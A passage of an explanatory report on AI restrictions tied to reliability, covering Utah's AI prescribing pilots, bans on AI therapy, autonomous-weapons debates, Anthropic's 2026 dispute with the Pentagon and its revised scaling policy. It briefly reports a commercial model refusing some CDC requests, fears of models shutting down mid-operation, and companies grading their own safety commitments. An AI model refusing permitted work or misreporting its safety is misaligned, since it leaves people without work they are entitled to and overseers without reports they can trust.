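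The first prescribing pilot began in December 2025 and covered about 190 common drugs for chronic conditions, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). The software, from the New York company Doctronic, can only renew prescriptions that a clinician has written. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) includes the company's proposed process. Patients prove their identity and photograph the pill bottle or its label. The software checks a national database for a more recent prescription, then asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and new illnesses. It either renews the prescription or passes the case to a doctor.

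Nolla Health's pilot, which began on 5 October 2026, goes further because the software diagnoses patients and starts new treatments. Patients pay a $4.99 subscription, answer health questions, upload photographs of their face and check in every week. The software can prescribe only treatments applied to the skin for mild to moderate acne. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars the company from implying that the state endorses its product, or using its terms of service to escape liability for medical harm.

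| | Doctronic's renewals | Nolla's acne treatment |
|---|---|---|
| First stage | A doctor approves each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy | Two doctors independently approve each prescription |
| Second stage | A doctor reviews each renewal soon after it goes out | Doctors review prescriptions every week, after they go out |
| Third stage | Doctors check a random sample of about 10% | Doctors check a monthly sample of at least 10% |

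Sources differ about Nolla's stages. Zaid Fadul, the company's chief medical adviser, said in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that doctors would check recommendations beforehand for the first 100 patients and afterwards for roughly the next 500. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives stricter conditions. A pilot like Nolla's can apply to leave the first stage only when the software and the doctors have agreed at least 95% of the time and the software has missed no "hard stops" in hundreds of cases. Hard stops are fixed rules that make the software refuse a patient or call a doctor, for example if the patient is under 18, pregnant or severely affected. A severe adverse event sends the whole pilot back to full review by doctors.

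### What 500 clean cases can show

Suppose doctors find no serious errors in Nolla's first 500 cases. By the zero-failure rule, they can be 95% confident that the true rate of serious errors is below about 0.6%, or one in 167. At a rate just under that limit, there would be almost 600 serious errors if 100,000 people used the service.

Utah can tolerate that uncertainty because the list of drugs is short. The permitted treatments include tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid, all applied to the skin. If the software picks the wrong one, the patient usually gets sore skin or goes some weeks without improvement, and can stop using it. The software can't prescribe isotretinoin, an acne pill that causes severe birth defects. The same 0.6% would be alarming for flecainide, a heart drug that can trigger a fatal rhythm in the wrong patient. Flecainide was on Doctronic's list until the state removed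 it.

A short list also makes the cases more alike, so 500 of them provide more information about the next one. At first, for example, Doctronic's pilot could leave the first stage after 250 renewals in total, an average of fewer than two for each drug on its list. The state has since changed the condition to 250 renewals within each group of medications. A group that passes without a serious error would have a serious-error rate below about 1.2%.

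Even for acne, 500 cases leave some risks poorly tested. Hard stops are tested only when a patient who should trigger one applies. If ten of the first 100 patients should have triggered a stop and the software caught all ten, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26%. Utah's patients may also differ from those elsewhere. Fewer than 2% of the state's residents are Black, so 500 typical patients would include fewer than ten Black people. Acne looks different on darker skin, and commercial face-analysis software has done much worse on groups that were scarce in its data.

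The third stage is weaker at detecting rare errors. If six of a month's 1,000 prescriptions contained a serious error, a random 10% sample would miss all six more than half the time. Regulators would then depend on complaints from patients and pharmacists.

### Company data and the pressure to move on

Critics of staged permission worry that the company seeking the next stage also supplies the evidence for it. Doctronic's application relied on a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth consultations, which the company presented as proof that its software could match human clinicians. The software's treatment plan agreed with the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, and its first diagnosis agreed in 81%. But the study covered urgent care, and the pilot was for renewing prescriptions for chronic illness. Agreement is also an imperfect measure, because a doctor and a program can make the same mistake,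 and a doctor who sees the program's answer first may agree partly out of trust in it.

Fadul said that Nolla had tested more than 10,000 cases before the launch and that the pilot was "just a chance to do it live". If those cases were typical of real patients and none had a serious error, they would put the serious error rate below 0.03%, which is far stronger evidence than the pilot can produce. But the company ran those tests itself, and the reason for a pilot is that such results may not hold for real patients.

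Companies also have a financial reason to leave the first stage. Doctronic charges patients $4 for a renewal, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, while a video visit with one of its doctors costs $39. At those prices, it probably can't afford to keep having a doctor check every renewal. Nolla hopes to treat patients from the age of 13 and is exploring birth control. The state office must foster innovation as well as protect the public.

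The sharpest challenge came from the state's own medical licensing board, where 11 of 14 members signed a letter on 20 April 2026 urging the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot immediately. They feared that the software would authorise refills without enough clinical oversight, and that financial motives would come before patients' safety. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* describes the pilot as the first in the country to allow autonomous AI renewals.

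The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that the pilot already met the standard of care because a doctor was still checking every renewal. They added that they could change or cancel it at any time and had no financial interest in the company, and complained that the board members had acted outside a public meeting. The state's main argument was sound for the first stage, but the board was objecting to what would happen when doctors stopped checking every renewal.

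The state has since responded to more of the criticism. Besides changing the 250-renewal rule, it removed flecainide and butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills, from the list. A medical board working group now discusses proposals with the AI office, and outside evaluators will vet new ones. The office says that companies can propose benchmarks but can't set them, that companies don't advance if they miss one, and that independent firms check developers' claims against the software's decision records. It also publishes the agreements, so outsiders can see the conditions.

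The office is less convincing when it says the agreements are written so that a company gains nothing by sending fewer cases to a doctor. The company has to pay for a doctor's time whenever the software hands over a case or a patient asks for a free consultation, which patients can do at any time. Auditors would need to look at the cases the software kept as well as those it passed on.

How well the audits work will matter more in the second and third stages. Zach Boyd, the office's director, told KSL that Nolla's monthly reports would cover "things like the number of patients that they've served, any outcomes they've observed". The reports may never include a patient who gets a rash and cancels the subscription without mentioning it.

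### States that keep AI out of therapy

Some states have not allowed even a first stage for AI in mental health care. In August 2025 Illinois passed its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which bars anyone from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides it. Therapists may use AI for administrative work such as scheduling and, if clients consent, for transcribing sessions. They may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients or make treatment decisions on its own. Each violation can be fined up to $10,000. A 2025 Nevada law forbids companies to claim that their AI can provide mental health care.

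Neither law sets a level of performance that would make AI therapy acceptable or a date for reviewing the ban, and neither authorizes a body to approve products. Even a developer with excellent trial results would have to persuade the legislature to amend the law.

Yet Illinois lawmakers gave a reason that sounds as if it could stop applying as AI improves. The act is meant to protect people from unqualified providers, including unregulated AI systems. An unqualified person can train and get a licence, but the act gives software no way to qualify. Like the EU's ban on emotion recognition at work, it responds to concerns about competence with a rule that doesn't lift if AI becomes more competent.

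Regulators have good reasons to be stricter about therapy than about acne. A conversation can't be limited the way prescribing can be limited to a short list of drugs, because it can turn from exam stress to suicide in a sentence. Doctors can see from a photograph whether a rash has cleared, but someone a chatbot has made worse may just stop replying. A missed suicide risk can't be put right afterwards. Even after 500 cases without a serious error, the true rate of serious errors could be as high as 0.6%, and few regulators would want to move therapy to the next stage with that risk.

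But a ban with no criterion for lifting it also has drawbacks. Illinois will produce little evidence of its own about whether AI therapy could be made safe. People who can't find or afford a therapist can still confide in a general-purpose chatbot, which may have fewer safeguards than a regulator-tested product.

Utah has conditionally allowed limited uses of AI in mental health. In December 2024 its AI office signed an agreement with ElizaChat, which was developing an app to support teenagers' mental wellness. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Mitigation Agreement with ElizaChat*, the company had to pass severe cases to trusted adults, and had 30 days to correct the app if it held conversations that legally require a licensed therapist. A 2025 Utah law then set rules for mental health chatbots, including limits on how they use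 personal information. The state says of clinical AI that "Nothing is excluded forever", but it demands more evidence where a wrong answer would do more harm. Fully automated therapy might not be allowed for many years under that policy, but a developer would know which office to ask and what kind of evidence to bring.

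## Can unreliability hold back autonomous weapons?

When an army wants a weapon that chooses its own targets, it writes the tests, judges the results and decides what to send into battle. It has no outside regulator like the state office that a company must satisfy before its software can prescribe acne treatments in Utah. Since the early 2010s critics have asked governments to hold these weapons back, and some wanted a halt only until the technology was good enough. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic tried to set a similar limit by contract, refusing to let the US military use its models in such weapons.

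The Pentagon defines an **autonomous weapon** as one that, once switched on, selects and attacks targets without further human action, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). If a person picks each target or group of targets, the weapon is semi-autonomous, and the Pentagon describes the person as "in the loop". If the weapon picks targets while an operator watches and can stop it, the operator is "on the loop". A missile that a pilot fires at a particular tank is semi-autonomous. A drone that circles over a district and attacks anything its software classifies as a tank is autonomous, even if someone can call it back.

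### A halt until robots do better than soldiers

Arkin (2015), a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued for a temporary halt to autonomous weapons in a magazine debate with Stephen Goose of Human Rights Watch, who wanted a ban. Arkin began by pointing out that soldiers have killed civilians for thousands of years. He doubted that people would ever reliably obey the laws of war under the stress and speed of modern combat.

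Robots might do better for several reasons. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure who is in front of it. It feels no anger or fear. It could combine information from many sensors faster than a person, and it could report crimes by the soldiers beside it. It might also avoid what psychologists call scenario fulfilment, in which people fit new information to what they already expect. Arkin mentioned the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 partly because of this error.

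Arkin asked only that robots behave better than human soldiers, whose conduct he called an "unfortunate low bar". He wanted a moratorium until governments had agreed on definitions and researchers had found out whether the technology could save civilians. Armies would then introduce it gradually, for narrow missions such as clearing rooms or guarding a border zone, in wars between states where few civilians were nearby, and alongside soldiers instead of in their place. This resembles the staged permission that California and Utah later used. But Arkin set no review date, gave no figure for how much better the robots had to be, and named no body to decide.

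Arkin's comparison with an ordinary soldier is also open to challenge. Some of the advantages he listed don't require a machine to make the decision. The pilot of a remotely controlled drone is also out of danger and has time to wait. Software can warn a soldier that a target looks like a civilian and leave the choice to the soldier, and Arkin himself welcomed such advisory systems. If soldiers with this advice made fewer mistakes than robots alone, using robots instead would lead to more civilian deaths, even if the robots did better than unaided soldiers. Defenders of autonomy can answer that an enemy may jam the link to a remote pilot, or that a person may react too slowly. Those are good military reasons, but they differ from Arkin's humanitarian one.

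The evidence would be hard to collect as well. By the rule of three, an army would need about 3,000 attacks without a wrongful one to show that its weapon wrongly attacks civilians less than once in 1,000 times. Exercises could supply some of these, but a real enemy hides among civilians and changes its methods once it learns how the weapon recognises targets. Investigators would have to establish who died in each attack, which is often impossible in a war. The failure rate of human soldiers is uncertain for the same reason, so it would be hard to know whether the weapon's was lower.

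Arkin called for a halt to development as well as use, but also for a strong research programme. Taken literally, these demands conflict, because researchers cannot find out whether a weapon protects civilians without developing it to some degree. The 1997 cloning commission avoided this problem by letting animal research continue.

### Reasons that would survive better targeting

Human Rights Watch called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons in 2012, before anyone had fielded them. In *Losing Humanity*, written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, it argued that machines could not reliably tell civilians from fighters or weigh likely civilian deaths against a military gain. It also argued that machines lack compassion, which sometimes stops soldiers from killing, and that nobody could fairly be held responsible for a machine's unlawful acts. Better software could resolve the problem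 of telling civilians from fighters, but probably not the other objections.

Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, took a position between Arkin's and the campaigners'. In 2013 he asked every country to declare a national moratorium on testing, producing, acquiring and using lethal autonomous robots until countries had agreed on an international framework. He doubted that the robots could obey the laws of war, but he also thought it might be wrong to let machines decide who dies even if they could follow those laws. Like the pauses on virus research, his moratorium would have ended when officials finished a procedure, whatever the technology could do by then. Governments did not adopt the plan, but they began discussing the weapons at the UN in Geneva.

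The philosopher Peter Asaro objected to autonomous weapons on principle in 2012, arguing that the right to life includes a right to have a person consider whether the killing is justified, much as a defendant has a right to a human judge. On this view, a machine that attacks only lawful targets still wrongs the people it kills, because no person has considered whether they should die.

A gunner who shells a trench doesn't consider each soldier in it either. Asaro's supporters can say that the gunner has at least judged that particular attack, but a commander who launches an autonomous weapon into a defined area has also made a judgment. These judgments differ in how much the person knows about the target. A commander who sends a drone to hunt tanks in an empty desert for ten minutes may know more than the gunner, while one who sends it to search a city for a week knows far less. Asaro's argument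 therefore seems stronger as a case against some uses of autonomous weapons than as a case against all of them.

Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that armies may only fight in ways that leave someone responsible for wrongful deaths, and so should not use autonomous weapons at all. On his account, if such a weapon killed soldiers who had surrendered, its programmers could not have foreseen the decision, its commander could not have controlled it, and nobody could meaningfully punish the machine.

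A government could make the commander responsible by law, and Wood's comparison of these weapons to a thermostat supports that approach. Sparrow replies that it is unfair to hold people responsible for what they could not control, even if it is convenient. But his objection weakens as a weapon becomes more predictable, because a commander who knows what it will do can fairly be held responsible for using it. So Sparrow's objection depends partly on reliability, although he presented it as one of principle.

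A ban would be hardest to defend if autonomous weapons turned out to kill far fewer civilians than soldiers do. It would then protect some people's dignity, but other people would die because of it. Campaigners can doubt that the weapons will perform this well, and can argue that governments would start more wars if fewer of their own soldiers died in them. Arkin's side also has a problem if the robots do better than soldiers only in the narrow missions he described, because an army that owns them will be tempted to use them elsewhere.

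### The Pentagon's own rule

The main American rule on these weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023. It does not ban autonomous weapons, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service, someone must understand the surroundings, decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and make sure that the use fits the laws of war and the rules for that mission. Nobody has to control the weapon by hand or approve each target.

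The directive also sets reliability requirements. Engineers must check the software and test the weapon in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. The weapon has to finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask for instructions. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development begins and again before troops receive them. Some weapons don't need this review, such as ship defences that shoot down incoming missiles under an operator's supervision. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in an emergency.

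In 2013 Human Rights Watch said the directive was in effect the world's first moratorium on lethal autonomous weapons, because the 2012 version was due to expire within ten years and required high-level approval for exceptions. The Pentagon has treated it as a way to approve such weapons. Its officials can approve a weapon without holding it to any published failure rate, and "appropriate" judgment can mean different things for different weapons. The reviewers also work for the organisation that wants the weapon, just as the NIH staff who decided which virus projects needed extra scrutiny worked for the agency funding them. But military reviewers have a reason to be careful that grant officers lack, because an unreliable weapon can kill their own troops.

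The directive is department policy, so the secretary of defense can rewrite it. Congress requires him to report and explain any change to its defence committees within 30 days. He must also report every year until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

The 2023 version was still in place in April 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that its definitions should be updated because the push to put AI into weapons had shown that people disagreed about what "autonomous weapons" meant.

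Other changes in 2026 encouraged the military to move faster. *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) reported the president's order in June, and *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) described how Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then created a new manager for unmanned systems. Some lawmakers wanted firmer limits. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that summer that a committee had approved rules, though its approval alone did not make them law.

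### Anthropic's two refusals

Anthropic's limit was narrower than the directive because it covered only its own model, Claude. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but always barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon accepted these terms, gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

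In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its staff. Officials told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

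Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei wrote that he based his proposals on knowledge of how the models behave and fail, and that he was not second-guessing the military's expertise. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Constantin (2026) described the emails in *Anthropic* after a court released them, and concluded that the argument was over who decides how the military uses advanced AI.

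Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an account the government did not dispute, Hegseth said that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said many other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 pm on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply goods needed for national defence.

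Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He thought mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values, but he accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence. He ruled them out because he thought today's most advanced AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make these systems more reliable, but said it had not accepted.

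Amodei did not say how reliable the models had to become, in which missions, or who would decide. The closest he came to setting a standard was comparing AI with the judgment of "highly trained, professional troops". This is a much higher bar than Arkin's, because it describes soldiers at their best, while Arkin wanted robots to beat soldiers who make terrible mistakes under pressure.

He also wrote that autonomous weapons needed proper oversight and guardrails, which did not yet exist. Better models would not remove this objection. The Pentagon would have to build much of that oversight, so Anthropic was in effect proposing to judge its customer's procedures as well as its own product.

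Anthropic's other statements make it less clear when the company would lift the limit. In a January essay, Amodei called for "bright red lines" against abuses of AI within democracies, and discussed both surveillance and autonomous weapons. The company told the court that removing its limits would contradict its "deeply held values". Anthropic could hold these values and still intend to lift the limit once the product is safe, but outsiders can't tell from these statements what evidence would be enough.

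### The Pentagon's reply

The Pentagon held that a supplier should not decide how the military uses what it buys. Military leaders answer to the president, Congress and the courts, while company executives do not answer to voters. If Anthropic could rule out one lawful use because it thought its product was not ready, another supplier could rule out a different use for a worse reason, perhaps in the middle of a war.

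The Pentagon also denied having any plan to use Claude for the two purposes, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. Anthropic could ask why, in that case, the Pentagon wouldn't agree by contract not to do so. The Pentagon could answer that the restriction would protect nobody and would only give a company a say over military decisions.

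A more practical worry was that the limits might interfere with an operation. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the military would have to call them in real time to get an exception. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) similarly argued that a vital supplier creates uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses.

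Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, denied wanting any part in operational decisions. Anthropic gave the court evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it could not see, change or switch off Claude once the military had installed it. Its restrictions therefore worked only as a promise in a contract. A model can still refuse a task because of its training, as the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. But the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each military version before using it, which gives them a chance to find such refusals.

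Because Anthropic had so little access, its limit was also hard to enforce. If an officer had used Claude in an autonomous weapon, the company might never have learned of it. The Pentagon objected to a veto that Anthropic could exercise only by suing or refusing to supply the next model.

### The blacklisting and the courts

President Trump announced on 27 February that every federal agency would stop using Anthropic's products, with six months for the military to phase them out. Hegseth then declared that military contractors could not do any business with the company. On 3 March he formally designated it a supply chain risk under two separate laws. The next day Michael emailed Amodei a revised draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

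Congress wrote these laws mainly with hostile outsiders in mind. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) points out that lawmakers were thinking of a Russian security firm and two Chinese telecommunications companies when they passed one of the laws in 2018. Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because appeals under each law go to a different court.

| | Court in San Francisco | Appeals court in Washington |
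|---|---|---|
| Law Hegseth used | A 2010 law on military computer systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| First order | 26 March: blocked the government's actions for the time being | 8 April: refused to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic | 25 September: for the Pentagon, by 2 to 1 |
| What followed | The government was expected to appeal | Anthropic asked on 13 October for a rehearing |

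In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing the company for criticising it, and had not given the company a fair chance to respond. Michael had set out the official reasons in a four-page memo, in which he feared that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. By the time of the ruling, the government had backed away from the idea that Anthropic had hidden access and argued instead that it could not trust the company. Lin's ruling also struck down the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was likely to appeal.

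The Washington court reached the opposite result under the 2018 law. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, accepted that restrictions could lead to "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and cause military operations to fail. The majority found it reasonable to label Anthropic a risk after its refusal, and rejected the retaliation claim. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

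Neither court decided whether Claude was reliable enough for an autonomous weapon. But the two judges in the majority had counted unpredictability in the Pentagon's favour. Katsas worried at the hearing that "the model is still unpredictable", and Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Amodei had cited much the same unpredictability as a reason to keep models like Claude out of weapons. Lin noted the government's concession that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box AI model. If a model is too unpredictable for the military to trust its supplier, it is hard to see why a rival's model would be safe to put in charge of a weapon.

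Anthropic has asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear the case. The company argues that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request. Vincent (2026), in an October article for DefenseScoop, reported their view that a lawful process would have examined the risks of the two uses. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted in November that the full court would probably take the case. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

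Even if Anthropic won its lawsuits completely, the Pentagon wouldn't have to accept its limits. Lin wrote that the military was free to choose its AI supplier, and Anthropic agreed. The lawsuits concern how severely the government may punish a company for keeping a limit.

### What the other suppliers agreed to

The Pentagon had alternatives because it had signed similar agreements with Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI in July 2025. For *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, Biddle (2026) obtained more than 400 pages of contract documents, many with large parts blacked out. Each of the four companies could earn up to $200 million for building prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting" and automated decision-making.

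OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work within hours of the break with Anthropic. The extract it published allowed all lawful purposes but barred its models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The value of that clause depends on Pentagon policy, and Directive 3000.09 requires only human judgment, a requirement that a fully autonomous weapon can meet. If the Pentagon loosened the directive, OpenAI's limit could loosen too.

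OpenAI argued that its protections were stronger than Anthropic's because it would run the models in the cloud with its own safety systems and have cleared staff involved. A company that runs the model can indeed notice misuse that Anthropic could not have seen. But the safeguards can only detect uses that break the agreed terms, and those terms let the Pentagon decide how much human control a weapon needs. Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in a message to staff, and apologised for the tone after the message leaked.

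The switch took about half a year. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports Michael's 10 September estimate that about 90% of the classified work had moved. Users of Maven, a military system that helps analysts find targets, had switched months earlier. Michael said they preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. He also thought depending on one model had been a mistake, whichever company made it.

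That lesson makes sense for an army, which shouldn't depend on a single supplier's quality or goodwill. It also means the next supplier to set a limit will have less influence than Anthropic had. When Claude was the only advanced model on the military's classified networks, losing it would have been a serious setback. With several models installed, officials can move the work to another one.

None of this shows that the new suppliers' models are choosing targets on their own. In April the Congressional Research Service wrote that the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using any advanced AI model of this kind in autonomous weapons. Many weapons that already choose their own targets, such as ship defences, use much simpler software, so limits on language models don't affect them.

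### Rules for every country

International talks could produce limits that a buyer cannot avoid by changing suppliers. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva for more than a decade, and a group of government experts there has worked on draft wording for possible rules. Governments disagree about whether the rules should be legally binding, which the United States and Russia have resisted.

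The talks work by consensus, so a single government can block a text. A country with advanced weapons has little reason to accept a binding limit unless it expects its rivals to comply, and compliance would be hard to verify. A remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one can look identical, and a software update could turn one into the other, so inspectors would have to examine software that armies want to keep secret.

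In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, proposed that governments prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict, and also those designed to attack people. For the remaining weapons it proposed limits on targets, places and duration, and requirements for human supervision. Better engineering could make a weapon predictable enough to avoid the first ban, but a weapon designed to attack people would stay forbidden however accurate it became. Rules like these would therefore keep some of their purpose as the technology improved.

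The Pentagon is organising faster than the diplomats. Hegseth has proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's drone efforts together, and a memo issued two months later set deadlines for creating it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The plan is for the command to start work by October 2027. Once it is running, the US military will have staff, budgets and tactics that depend on these weapons, which would make strict rules harder to accept.

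### What a supplier can achieve by refusing

Anthropic's limit on using Claude in autonomous weapons lasted more than a year while the Pentagon accepted it, and it hardly constrained the military as long as officials had no plan for that use. It broke down when officials objected to the principle, although no one had shown that the models had become reliable enough. Anthropic kept its promise but lost a customer, and the military found other models. Police also found other suppliers after IBM, Amazon and Microsoft limited facial recognition, since specialist firms were still selling it.

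The refusal had some effect beyond Anthropic. It made officials explain their position, and a court released emails that would normally have stayed private. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Some members of Congress called for rules on the military's use of AI.

The Pentagon's response may also have discouraged other companies from setting limits of their own. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, which has probably made any supplier that was considering limits more cautious. The public evidence doesn't settle whether any were, though Hegseth's remark that other vendors had never raised such concerns suggests that few were.

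When the Pentagon switched suppliers, it also lost Amodei's offer of joint research on reliability. A developer knows more than its customers about how its model fails, and Amodei had offered to share that knowledge. A supplier that has watched the government blacklist a competitor has a reason to keep quiet about its own model's weaknesses. That could make it harder for the Pentagon's reviewers to find out when a weapon is ready, even if they sincerely want to know.

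Congress could set a limit that applies to every company's models. The Congressional Research Service suggested that lawmakers could turn Directive 3000.09 into law, require the Pentagon to report more about its use of AI models, or withhold money from particular uses while the technology remained too risky. Withholding money would be a reliability-contingent restriction backed by the budget, like the US clause on gene-edited embryos. Lawmakers would still have to decide what evidence they would need before releasing the money, and whether anyone outside the Pentagon would check it.

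## Who checks the condition, and what binds the promise?

When Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons, it relied on its own judgment that the models were not reliable enough. AI companies also make promises about when their models are safe enough to build and release. Under most of these promises, the company sets the condition, runs the tests and announces the result.

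### How an if-then promise works

Anthropic published the first promise of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. If a model became capable enough to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, the company would have to add stronger safeguards against misuse and theft, or pause if it couldn't add them in time. A later version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), described this as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risks acceptable.

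Northside's rule starts with a ban that ends when the software proves reliable, whereas an if-then promise starts with permission. A dangerous capability triggers the promise's restriction, which ends once safeguards work well enough. The reliability that matters is mostly that of the safeguards, meaning how rarely they let a dangerous request through or let a thief copy the model.

People who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can still agree on what a company should do if it does. The company can also keep selling its models until there is a reason to stop. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research group GovAI, count 11 other companies that have adopted similar frameworks.

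Anthropic has used the "then" part at least once. In May 2025 it switched on its third level of safeguards for some models as a precaution, without being certain that the models had crossed the threshold. The safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons.

### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

Anthropic rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026, keeping its existing safeguards but withdrawing much of what it had promised to do later.

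| | Policy before February 2026 | Policy from February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| If the safeguards aren't ready | Pause development and release | No promise to pause |
| Existing protections against biological and chemical weapons | Required | Required, whatever rivals do |
| Protection against theft by foreign governments | A company commitment for more capable models | A recommendation for the whole industry |
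| Plans for the next few years | Broad standards, mostly undefined | Published goals that the company grades itself on |
| Public account of the risk | Documents on individual models | A risk report every three to six months |

Anthropic calls the new goals "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and gave three reasons for the change (Anthropic, 2026). First, the thresholds were "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models were available before such studies finished. Second, the US government had moved slowly on AI safety and become more interested in competitiveness. Third, no company could meet the highest requirements alone. RAND had said that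 security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that the company felt "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" while competitors carried on. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic also argued that the old policy had given it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

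The announcement came on the day Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum. The company said the two were unrelated, but Gizmodo found that hard to believe. Its article *Anthropic Rolls Back Safety Protocols*, which quotes Kaplan's remarks, offered a less charitable reading of the nonbinding goals, that Anthropic saw no point in restraining itself because the public had never been able to enforce the old ones.

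Williams and Freund also reacted badly at first. They feared that Anthropic would now be more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because breaking a promise to pause would have caused a scandal, while admitting a high risk in a report would not. They came round to the change partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. The old policy had an escape clause in a footnote, which in 2023 applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a catastrophe. The second version, in 2024, widened it to cover any rival about to reach one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund thought it better to admit such limits than to keep a promise the company would not follow. They still objected that Anthropic is "grading its own homework", because it sets its goals, judges its progress and decides what to redact.

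Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, has been a more persistent critic. He listed the revision among nine signs that Anthropic was not living up to its reputation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that Dario Amodei replied publicly in October, conceding some of the other points but defending the new policy as necessary for flexibility. Amodei argued that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry only if it stays among the leading developers, and he listed commercially costly safety measures it had taken, including strict filters on biology.

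The competition argument is serious, since a pause by one careful company could leave the others ahead. But it is unrelated to the exit criterion. Anthropic didn't show that its safeguards had become good enough or that the danger was smaller than it had thought. The promise to pause eroded, in the sense used for facial recognition and whaling, although Anthropic had never had to pause.

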